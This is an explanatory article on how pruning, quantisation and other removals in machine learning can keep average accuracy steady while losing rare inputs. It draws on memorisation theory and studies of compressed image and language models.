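# Over-optimisation and fragility in learned systems: what is lost when alternatives are removed

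## Why average scores hide the loss of rare cases

Over-optimisation in machine learning means pushing a system's score on some measure so far that things outside the measure get worse. This often happens when developers remove something, such as weights from a network to reduce the computation it needs, or odd examples from its training data. The average score stays about the same, but the system may have become fragile, failing on unusual inputs it used to get right while handling ordinary ones as well as before.

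A learned system, or model, is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Most current models are neural networks, in which an input passes through layers of simple units, and numbers called weights set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs match the correct answers, or labels, on a set of training examples. Developers then run the model on a test set of examples kept out of training. Test accuracy is the share of these that the model gets right. A model's capacity is the amount of detail it can fit, and it grows roughly with the number of weights.

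Accuracy is an average over a whole test set. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, point out that such an aggregate score often obscures where the mistakes fall. A model that spreads 500 mistakes evenly over its inputs gets the same score as a model that makes all 500 on one kind of input. Tosh and Hsu study the stricter goal of a single model that does about as well within every group as the best model for that group alone.

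The test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, but the inputs a model receives in use may not. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Because of it, a kind of input that hardly appears in the test set can be common in use.

### Common and rare inputs

Some kinds of input are far more common than others. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the example of bird pictures, which show many species from different angles, close up, in foliage or against the sky. In a long-tailed distribution, a few kinds are common and many are rare, and the rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the data even though each is negligible alone. The standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most frequent kind is proportional to 1/i. In a random sample of 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds with these frequencies,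 about 17% of the examples will be the only one of their kind in the sample.

A model often cannot get such a lone example right by generalising from the rest. It has to memorise it, and Feldman gives that word an exact meaning:

mem(i) = Pr(correct label on example i, after training with i) − Pr(correct label on example i, after training without i)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because the example was in the training data. Memorising one photograph of an odd bird helps if more birds like it turn up later, but gains almost nothing if the photograph was a one-off. Nobody can tell which it was from a single example, so a training method that avoids fitting one-offs will also miss the rare kinds that do come back. Feldman calculates that, in the Zipf example, a method that fits lone examples badly has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the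 best possible method.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, named this the long tail theory. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that the theory assumes rare kinds make up a fairly large part of the data, say 5–10%, and that memorising helps when few labels are wrong but can hurt when many are. According to *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare kinds are statistically indistinguishable during training, so a developer who cleans the data removes some real noise but may also remove useful rare examples.

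Compression, meaning any method that reduces the storage or computation a trained model needs, leaves the model less capacity to memorise. Feldman calculated how much error a limit on memorisation would add for two groups of unequal size. Each group contains 5,000 kinds of input with Zipf frequencies and ten possible labels, but the larger group supplies 50,000 training examples and the smaller only 10,000. Requiring that mem(i) not exceed one half for any example adds about 1.5 points of error in the larger group and about 3.5 in the smaller. The calculation assumes that the label of one kind gives no clue to the label of another. Real kinds resemble each other, so the real increases are probably smaller, but the same limit can still add more error in the smaller group.

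### A loss of half a point

Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs, 100 of them of a rare kind. The full model gets 80 of those 100 right. After compression or some other removal, the reduced model gets 30 right. Recall on the rare kind, the share of those inputs that the model identifies correctly, has fallen from 80% to 30%. This is a severe loss for anyone who depends on that kind, but the 50 lost answers lower accuracy on the whole test set by only half a percentage point.

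Half a point is also easy to win back elsewhere. Suppose the full model gets 95% of the 9,900 common inputs right, and the reduced model does very slightly better on them:

| | Inputs | Full model, correct | Reduced model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,900 | 9,405 (95.0%) | 9,455 (95.5%) |
| Rare | 100 | 80 (80%) | 30 (30%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,485 (94.85%) | 9,485 (94.85%) |

The change in the aggregate score equals the rare share times the change on rare inputs, plus the common share times the change on common inputs. In the last row, this is 0.01 × (−50) + 0.99 × (+0.505), or about zero. The rarer a kind of input is, the smaller the gain on common inputs needed to hide a loss on it. These shares describe the test set and may differ in use. At a hospital or in a country where one input in ten is of the rare kind, the full model's accuracy is 93.5% and the reduced model's is about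 89%.

Gains and losses do cancel in practice. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed language model (a network that generates text) and its original, both run on the same questions. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models differed in which questions they got right. The median change across the 145 was 7.2% of the questions. In the most extreme comparison, on 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh warns that an exact balance is more likely to occur by chance on a small test, and that most of the comparisons involve volunteer-uploaded compressed versions of 2023 models. The counts also include every question that changed, common or rare, so they show that an average can stay the same while many correct answers are lost, but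 not what kind of answers those were.

In medical imaging, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients that the labels did not distinguish. The subsets with poor performance had features such as low prevalence, poor labels and subtle visual signs. Splitting the test set into groups helps, but each group's accuracy is also an average and can hide failures on rare cases. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) lists a subgroup on which a classifier reached an accuracy of 0.91 but caught only 15% of the positive cases (a sensitivity of 0.15). Accuracy was high because most cases were negative, and the classifier correctly cleared 98% of those.

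Neither of these medical findings involves removing anything. A model can do badly on rare inputs because it never learned them, so a low score on a rare group does not prove that compression or anything else removed an ability.

### What developers remove

When several alternatives do equally well on common inputs, a developer or an automatic procedure may choose among them by average score. One of the rejected alternatives may have been the only one that handled some rare input, but that input had too little weight in the average to affect the choice.

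The alternatives can be parts of a network. Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole units, quantisation stores the numbers with fewer bits, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Removing a part that contributes almost nothing on common inputs may be harmless, but that part may have mattered for inputs that were rare in the developer's sample. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2020) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that pruned image classifiers fail more on some inputs than on others.

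Removal can start in the data, before training. When four people label a comment harmless and a fifth labels it a threat, the usual practice is to keep the majority label. The fifth person may have misread the comment, or may have been the only one to recognise a slur. Filters that drop unusual examples have the same problem, since an unusual example might be an error or the only one of its kind.

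Rival learned rules are harder to see because nobody decides to delete them. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows it on grass. A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the green background both fit those photographs perfectly, and they give different answers only when the setting changes, as with a cow on a beach. When several different learned rules fit the training data equally well, the problem is called underspecification, as in the title of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). Training settles on some rule or mixture of rules, and ordinary test accuracy gives no reason to prefer another.

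A language model can produce many different answers to one question. Developers often train it further on the answers that earn a high reward, for example from human raters, which makes that kind of answer more probable and other kinds less so. An unusual kind of solution that was correct on a few hard problems can become so improbable that the model no longer produces it in any reasonable number of attempts.

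Diversity is how much models, or samples from one model, differ in their outputs for the same input. An ensemble keeps some of this diversity by combining the predictions of several models. According to *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), the usual method is to train one design from different random seeds and combine the resulting models' predictions by voting. A random seed is the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

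### When a failure counts as a loss

Chance complicates the subject because two models of the same design, trained on the same data with different seeds, will disagree on some inputs even when nothing has been removed. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) describes how models with nearly the same accuracy can still differ in their predictions. Researchers call the amount of this disagreement churn.

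A failure counts as a loss only if the fuller system got the input right, the reduced system gets it wrong, and the difference exceeds the variation between two training runs of the same system. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) use the first two conditions to define "lost knowledge" as the questions that the original model answers correctly and the compressed model does not. They also sorted questions by how well known the facts were. Accuracy fell by a larger proportion on well-known facts than on obscure ones, so researchers need to measure in each case whether losses fall on rare inputs.

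The third condition matters more than it may seem to. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, trained one small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Results on single images varied much more. One test image was classified correctly in 60.7% of the runs. If two of those runs are chosen at random, the chance that the first gets this image right and the second gets it wrong is 0.607 × 0.393, or about 24%, and in those cases the image would look like lost knowledge even though neither network had been compressed.

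In the worked example, the half-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to the random seed. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained 500 networks on CIFAR-10 and found accuracies around 90.5% about as common as those around 91%. The fall in recall on the rare kind is much harder to attribute to chance. Jordan found that after full training a network's errors on different test images are close to independent of one another. If that holds for the 100 rare inputs, recall of 80% should vary between runs with a standard deviation of at most 4 points, and the gap between two runs should have a standard deviation of at most 5.7. The 50-point fall is almost nine times that, though the same 50 answers could pass for noise in the aggregate score.

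The assumption of independence may not hold for rare inputs. A run might learn or miss a rare kind as a whole, so that its errors occur together and recall varies much more between runs. Jordan found more variation under distribution shift. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary kind of test image and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a still larger standard deviation, 28.8 points over ten seeds, for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes do not alter the answer. It cites a standard deviation of 0.1 for ImageNet accuracy over 50 seeds. A researcher who wants to know the normal variation on a rare group has to train several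 models and measure it on that group.

When the removal involves chance, testing a single reduced model is not enough to show what is lost. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation* (2026) includes experiments that damage language models at random. Two random draws of the same kind and strength of damage led to accuracies that differed by a median of 11.7 points.

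## How pruning and quantisation decide what to remove

A pruning program usually scores each weight by estimating how much the network depends on it, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. The developer often then trains the network further so that the remaining weights can make up for the missing ones. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights and then repeats most of the original training. Ten rounds leave about 11% of the weights. Jin and colleagues note that developers can often remove 80–90% of a network's weights without raising its test error.

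The developer also chooses whether the program ranks weights across the whole network, within each layer, or only among those that feed the same unit. Some methods keep exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that certain graphics chips can process faster. The same steps can also remove larger parts, such as units, layers or the experts of a mixture-of-experts model (sub-networks that each handle some of the tokens).

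### Scores for single weights

The simplest score is magnitude, the absolute value of the weight. It rests on the assumption that a weight near zero contributes little to the output, and computing it requires no data.

Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, instead estimates how much the loss would rise. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately

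change in loss ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

Here g is the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss as the weight changes, and h is the curvature, meaning how fast that slope itself changes. Training ends near a point where the slope is about zero, so the first term drops out and the score is

score = ½ × h × w²

By this score, a large weight can be safe to remove if the loss is nearly flat in its direction. The formula leaves out interactions between weights, although removing two together may raise the loss by more or less than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. A later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, partly accounts for these interactions.

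SNIP uses the first term instead, scoring each weight as |w × g| before training, when gradients are still far from zero. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) compares SNIP with GraSP, which scores each weight as −w × (Hg). H is the table of curvatures for all pairs of weights, and Hg is that weight's entry in the product of H and the list of gradients. GraSP is meant to keep the weights that the network needs to continue learning after pruning.

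Repeated retraining is rarely affordable for a large language model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Wanda, which needs none. The score of the weight from input j to unit i is

score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖, the norm of input j, is the square root of the sum of its squared values over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the calibration data. Suppose a unit has two weights, 0.5 and 1, and the inputs they multiply are usually about 10 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.5 and takes away a contribution of 5. Wanda removes the other weight and takes away a contribution of 1. The difference is important in large language models because a few of their internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest.

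To apply Wanda, Sun and colleagues ran 128 sequences of web text through the model. In each layer they removed the lowest-scoring weights feeding each unit, then recomputed the inputs to the next layer using the pruned weights. With half the weights removed, the average accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. The accuracy of the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 fell from 67.1% to 67.0% with Wanda and to 60.9% with magnitude pruning.

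Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. If the loss is the squared change in one unit's output, Optimal Brain Damage's score, ½ × h × w², is exactly the square of Wanda's. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the weights that Wanda keeps as "both large and frequently used". But Wanda can also keep a weight whose input is rare, if that input is strong and occurs in the calibration data, because the norm squares each value before adding. An input with a value of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere has the same norm as an input with a value of 1 on every token.

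### Rounding and error compensation

Language models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation to four bits allows only 16 values for each group of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.2. Any weight between −0.05 and 0.05 becomes zero, so coarse rounding also prunes the smallest weights.

A unit may add up thousands of inputs, and the rounding errors add up too. GPTQ reduces the total by rounding the weights in sequence and adjusting the ones still to come, so that the layer's outputs on the calibration data change as little as possible. After it rounds weight q from w_q to ŵ_q, it changes each remaining weight k by

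change in w_k = −(w_q − ŵ_q) × [H⁻¹]_kq ÷ [H⁻¹]_qq

H records how strongly each pair of inputs to the layer varied together in the calibration data, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022) used this method in *GPTQ* to reduce models with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours of GPU time, with what they describe as negligible loss of accuracy. SparseGPT, a pruning method, makes similar corrections after removing weights.

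Suppose two inputs to a unit almost always have the same value, and their weights are 0.24 and 0.33. Together the weights contribute 0.57 times that value. Rounding each weight separately gives 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 0.5. With compensation, the program rounds the first weight to 0.2 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.37 and rounds to 0.4. The total is then 0.6, so the error is 0.03 instead of 0.07.

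Suppose that on a rare kind of input, only the second input to the unit is active. The original weight was 0.33. Separate rounding gives 0.3, an error of 0.03, but the compensated weight is 0.4, an error of 0.07. The error is larger because the correction relied on the two inputs varying together, which they don't do here. Compensation can therefore reduce the average error while increasing the error on inputs missing from the calibration data, though this example doesn't establish how often that happens in real models.

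### Why an averaged score undervalues rare inputs

Scores that use data combine a weight's effects on many inputs into one number. For example, a network might have two weights of size 1, A and B, where A affects only the common inputs and B affects only the rare 1%.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature on common inputs (99%) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Curvature on rare inputs (1%) | 0 | 10 |
| Average curvature | 0.198 | 0.1 |
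| Score, ½ × average curvature × 1² | 0.099 | 0.05 |
| Extra loss on each affected input after removal | 0.1 | 5 |

B has the lower score, so the program removes it first. This is the right choice for keeping average loss low. Out of 10,000 inputs, removing A would add 0.1 to the loss on 9,900, or 990 in total, while removing B adds 5 to the loss on 100, or 500 in total. But removing B does much more harm to each input it affects. Classifiers usually measure loss as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If that probability was 90%, an extra loss of 0.1 lowers it to about 81%, which leaves the answer unchanged, whereas an extra loss of 5 lowers it to about 0.6%, which makes the answer almost certainly wrong.

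B would get the higher score if rare inputs made up more than about 2% of the data. In a random calibration sample of 128 inputs, that requires at least three rare inputs, which happens in about 14% of samples. About 28% of samples contain no rare inputs, so B scores zero. A developer can make B more likely to get the higher score by deliberately including rare inputs in the calibration data.

In real networks, most weights probably affect both common and rare inputs, so pruning will keep some weights that the rare inputs need because the common ones use them too. The curvature formula is also an approximation for small changes, and setting a weight of 1 to zero may not be a small change.

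### Why rare inputs may need capacity of their own

Feldman's long-tail theory gives a reason why a network might need weights that matter only on rare inputs. When a rule learned from common inputs doesn't work on a rare one, the network may have to memorise that example, which usually takes extra capacity. A method that limits capacity will fit the example only if doing so reduces training loss enough to justify the capacity it uses.

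Feldman also derived a minimum price for failing to fit lone examples:

extra error ≥ τ × (expected number of lone examples that the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α² × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a kind of input, and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The chance that a kind appears exactly once in the training data is proportional to α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once. In Feldman's Zipf example, τ is about 0.47/n, while the rarest kind has a frequency of about 0.09/n. Some lone examples are one-offs, but the average one belongs to a kind common enough to be worth learning. Multiplying 0.47 by the 17% of examples that are the only one of their kind gives about 8 percentage points of error, which lucky guesses among ten labels reduce to Feldman's 7.

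Limiting memorisation can also add more error for a group that is more varied, even if the group is no smaller. When Feldman raised the number of kinds in the larger group from 5,000 to 25,000 but kept its 50,000 training examples, the error added by the same limit rose from about 1.5 points to 3.1.

These are calculations about an idealised learner. To test the theory on real photographs, Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of each training image i on each test image j in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*:

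infl(i, j) = Pr(correct on j, after training with i) − Pr(correct on j, after training without i)

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated how individual training images affect a network's accuracy on individual test images. Leaving out each image in turn would have required millions of training runs, so the study trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks that had seen a given image with those that had not. It then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the network had memorised the training image and that image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet it found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set). For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an influence that large.

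On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in such pairs and trained again. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The strongest influences almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, which makes those pairs less interesting. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects from different sets of photographs. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, later work on text also supported the theory.

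Memorisation does not seem to be confined to one easily protected part of a network. When Feldman and Zhang fixed the earlier layers of a network and retrained only the last, they found 38 clearly memorised training images, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network. Most of the memorising had therefore happened before the last layer. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that the benefit of memorising rare examples can extend beyond similar examples to new combinations of features.

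Feldman and Zhang, however, removed training images rather than weights. Their experiment shows that some rare test images depend on a single memorised example, but not that pruning erases what the network learned from that example.

### Gradients and curvature by group

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, connected pruning to groups directly. They applied the approximation behind Optimal Brain Damage to each group separately. If pruning moves the whole list of weights by a distance d, the extra loss R for group a satisfies

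R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ × d + ½ × λ_a × d² + smaller terms

where ‖g_a‖ is the size of the group's gradient and λ_a is the largest curvature of the group's loss in any direction. All groups share the same d, so any difference in the bound comes mainly from the gradient and the curvature.

Smaller groups tend to have larger gradients. At the end of training, the average gradient over all the data is about zero, but each group's gradient need not be. If 99% of inputs are common and 1% are rare, the two groups' gradients cancel only if the rare group's is 99 times as large and points the other way. Some change in the weights would still lower the rare group's loss, but the common inputs outweigh it. Pruning may happen to move the weights in the opposite direction, which would raise the rare group's loss quickly.

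Curvature tends to be larger for groups close to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to another. For a classifier with two labels, one term in Tran and colleagues' bound on curvature is p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of the labels. This term is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Predictions for a group are therefore easier to disturb when p is near 0.5, and a small change may flip them.

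Tran and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, with a network that classified ethnicity. The largest group, "White", made up 42% of the images, and pruning barely affected its accuracy, which rose at high sparsity. The group "Others", which made up 7%, began with lower accuracy and a larger gradient, and its accuracy dropped sharply as sparsity increased. Group size alone may not explain the difference, because a catch-all category is probably also harder to recognise.

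The formula gives an upper limit, so a group with a high limit may still lose little. In another of their tests on UTKFace, they pruned a small network without any correction for fairness. The accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups was 17.9 percentage points at 30% sparsity and 13.4 at 90%. The gap was smaller with more pruning, although the limit for every group rises with sparsity.

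### Pruning that never looks at data

The two-weight example cannot explain the UTKFace results, because Tran and colleagues used magnitude pruning, which scores each weight by its size. These scores don't average over inputs, so they can't undercount rare ones. Weights A and B both have size 1, so they get the same score.

The bias could still enter through training, which does average over the data. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls every weight towards zero. If a weight matters only for rare inputs, the training data counteracts this pull less, and the weight may end up smaller. Magnitude would then partly reflect how often a weight was used in training, but the penalty is usually weak, so the effect could be slight.

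Random pruning is a cleaner test because it uses no score. Khalid and colleagues applied magnitude, SNIP, GraSP and random pruning to networks that diagnose diseases from chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. They recorded the sparsity at which performance on each disease first fell by a fifth. Rarer diseases tended to reach that point at lower sparsity under all four methods. A fifth is a smaller absolute drop for a disease that the network already recognised poorly, so this measure may exaggerate the pattern. The scores are also hard to compare, because only the SNIP and GraSP networks were trained after pruning.

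*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* reports similar evidence from language models. Within the same model, random damage made short-answer tasks fail in nearly the same order as Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ did. Using an averaged score to decide what to remove can add to the loss on rare inputs, but much of that loss probably comes from how weakly the network held those answers before compression.

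### When pruning improves a model

Pruning sometimes raises test accuracy. The traditional explanation is regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Jin and colleagues found that this is only part of the reason. They trained an image classifier for as long as a pruned one, with the same repeated training, but removed no weights. On CIFAR-10 it did as well as every pruned version that kept more than 1% of its weights, so the improvement in those versions came from the extra training.

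Removing weights helped when some training labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 15%, 30% or 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Pruning to the best sparsity lowered test error by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points respectively. The pruned networks fitted the wrong labels much less well than the correct ones, whereas the unpruned networks fitted both almost equally well. Training a narrower network from the start had a similar effect, which suggests that the benefit came from having fewer weights and not from pruning in particular.

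This fits Feldman's theory better than it may seem to. Random wrong labels fall mostly on ordinary images, and the network can learn the right label from the many correctly labelled images like them, so forgetting the errors does no harm. A lone example of a rare kind has no similar images to make up for forgetting it, and a network with too little capacity to memorise the errors may also have too little to memorise that example.

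Jin and colleagues also claim that pruning harms groups of examples only at relatively high sparsity. They grouped training images by how strongly each one affected learning and measured how well the network fitted each group. They did not measure test accuracy on rare classes, and they say their work does not address unequal effects across label categories. Their method retrains the network after every round of pruning, so the result may not apply to Wanda, which removes half of a language model's weights without retraining.

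Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) show in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* that their guarantee on a network's test performance improves as more of the network is pruned before training, up to a certain threshold. They also prove that when some larger share is pruned, the network can still fit its training data perfectly by memorising noise, while doing no better than random guessing on new inputs.

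## What pruned image classifiers lose

The claim that pruning harms some inputs much more than others goes back to experiments on image classifiers that Hooker and colleagues first released in 2019. They used the datasets CIFAR-10, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces). For each dataset and compression level, they trained 30 networks with different random seeds so that they could compare groups of networks instead of single pairs.

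Hooker and colleagues applied magnitude pruning in steps during training, until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the network's weights were removed. A removed weight still received updates and could return if it grew large enough. They also tested three kinds of quantisation, which reduced finished networks from 32 bits per weight to 16 or 8 without retraining.

The researchers first compared accuracy on whole classes. They subtracted each network's accuracy on all images from its accuracy on each class, so that a loss spread evenly over the classes would not count. They then tested whether the 30 pruned networks differed from the 30 uncompressed ones on this measure by more than chance would explain. On ImageNet, 90% sparsity lowered average accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%, and 637 of the 1,000 classes shifted significantly. Some of these classes improved relative to the average, but the typical loss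 was larger than the typical gain.

The 637 classes with a significant shift are most of the classes in ImageNet, although Hooker and colleagues describe the harm as limited to a small subset. A significant shift may still be small, because averaging over 30 networks makes small differences detectable. We also can't conclude from this result that pruning harms rare classes, because most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images. If pruning damages something rare here, it must be unusual images within a class.

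### Pruning identified exemplars

To find the individual images that pruning affects, Hooker and colleagues compared the label that the pruned networks gave each image most often with the label that the uncompressed networks gave it most often. An image is a pruning identified exemplar if the two labels differ. For example, if 22 of the 30 uncompressed networks label a photograph "canoe" and 17 of the 30 pruned networks label it "paddle", the photograph is a pruning identified exemplar, whichever label is correct.

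| ImageNet networks | Average accuracy | Classes that shifted significantly | Pruning identified exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
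| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, about 10% of the ImageNet test images qualified, compared with 2% of those in CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the pruned CIFAR-10 networks still had enough weights for their easier task.

Next, 85 volunteers examined 1,230 ImageNet images. About half were pruning identified exemplars, but the volunteers did not know which.

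| What the volunteers reported | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 59% | 40% |
| A choice between very similar classes | 44% | 9% |
| A wrong or inadequate label | 20% | 9% |
| A drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 6% | 3% |
| Blur, overlaid text or other poor quality | 14% | 14% |

Many of the affected images therefore have no single right answer. A photograph of a canoe often shows a paddle too. If the label is "canoe", a network that switches to "paddle" is marked wrong even though it can still recognise canoes. The abstract forms are the clearest examples of unusual class members, and they were uncommon in both groups.

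### How much of the change is noise

Pruning to 90% sparsity changed the networks' answers on roughly 5,100 test images. Before pruning, the networks were right on only about 40% of these images, compared with 77% of the whole test set. The other 3,000 or so answers were wrong, so changing them does not count as a loss.

Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with compression. If 60% of all training runs labelled an image "canoe" and 40% labelled it "paddle", two groups of 30 networks trained in the same way would have different most frequent labels almost a quarter of the time. Hard images with several plausible labels are the most likely to split like this, and the volunteers found such images among the exemplars.

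The 16-bit networks suggest how many exemplars arise by chance. Rounding from 32 to 16 bits barely changes the weights, and average accuracy changed by only 0.03 percentage points. Yet 2,019 images qualified as pruning identified exemplars, more than the 1,819 that qualified after pruning 30% of the weights. If chance produces about 2,000 exemplars at any level of compression, 50% sparsity adds fewer than 200, and 90% sparsity adds about 3,100. These estimates are rough, and comparing two groups of 30 uncompressed networks would measure the noise directly.

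The class results need a similar correction. Hooker and colleagues tested each of 1,000 classes at the 5% significance level, and they describe no adjustment for running that many tests. About 50 classes would therefore pass by chance even if none had really changed. The counts for 16-bit weights (58) and 30% sparsity (68) are close to 50, while those for 70% and 90% sparsity are far above it.

The evidence for uneven damage on ImageNet is strong at high sparsity and weak at low sparsity. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy also fell by four points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have had some warning.

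### Distorted photographs and night scenes

Hooker and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on copies of the test images altered with distortions absent from the training data, such as blur, fog and noise. Pruning to 90% sparsity lowered accuracy on brightened images from 69.5% to 64.1%, a little more than the four-point fall on ordinary images. With impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels extreme values, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3%. This was a relative loss of 40%, compared with about 5% on ordinary images. At 70% sparsity, the relative loss under impulse noise was 10%.

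A test on ImageNet-A is less informative because the uncompressed networks could hardly do the task, so they had little accuracy to lose. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because neural networks get them wrong. Hooker and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 60% in relative terms at 90% sparsity. In absolute terms, it fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, or from about 67 correct answers to 27.

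Cygert and Czyżewski (2021), in *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, ran a similar test on networks that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects in street scenes. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a network finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. At 95% sparsity, the score fell from 0.352 to 0.323 on clean images and from 0.152 to 0.115 on images with simulated weather and lighting changes. The second fall is much larger as a proportion (24% against 8%) but only slightly larger in absolute terms. Tests on noisy images could not show any loss from pruning, because the uncompressed network already scored zero on them.

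Cygert and Czyżewski examined a more natural change of conditions by training networks on daytime photographs and testing them on night-time ones. At 50% sparsity, the night score rose slightly, from 0.392 to 0.396. At 95%, it fell to 0.331, a loss of 16%, while the daytime score fell by 12%.

Training data made a bigger difference than pruning in these tests. Cygert and Czyżewski added blur, noise and colour changes to the training images and removed half of the network's filters (small groups of weights that each detect one pattern). The pruned network scored 0.243 on the simulated weather, compared with 0.152 for an unpruned network trained without the altered images. So a smaller network can still cope with unusual conditions if its training includes similar ones.

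### Blond men and blond women

On CelebA, where the networks had to decide whether a face had blond hair, a stable average seems to hide a large effect. At 90% sparsity, average accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 94.07%, although 16% of the test images became pruning identified exemplars. Accuracy on those images was about 50%. With only two possible labels, every changed prediction either corrects an error or introduces one, so the gains and losses must have nearly balanced.

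Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, asked which groups of people the new errors affected. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. At 95% sparsity, the rate at which the networks wrongly labelled people blond rose by about 50% for men and 6% for women. They conclude that compression preserves average performance by sacrificing performance on under-represented features.

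The figures for men and women support this less clearly than they appear to. A man whom the network wrongly calls blond is a man without blond hair, and such men are common in CelebA. Errors on the rare group, blond men, appear in the rate of missed blond hair, which rose much less for men than for women:

| Error | Uncompressed | 95% sparsity | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a man without blond hair blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
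| Calls a woman without blond hair blond | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6% |
| Misses a blond man | 62.7% | 67.9% | 8% |
| Misses a blond woman | 19.1% | 26.8% | 40% |

Compression reduced recall by about 5 points for blond men and about 8 for blond women. However, the uncompressed networks recognised only 37% of blond men, so they had fewer correct answers to lose in that group. The proportion of recall that survived compression was slightly lower for blond men, the rare group (about 86%), than for blond women (about 90%).

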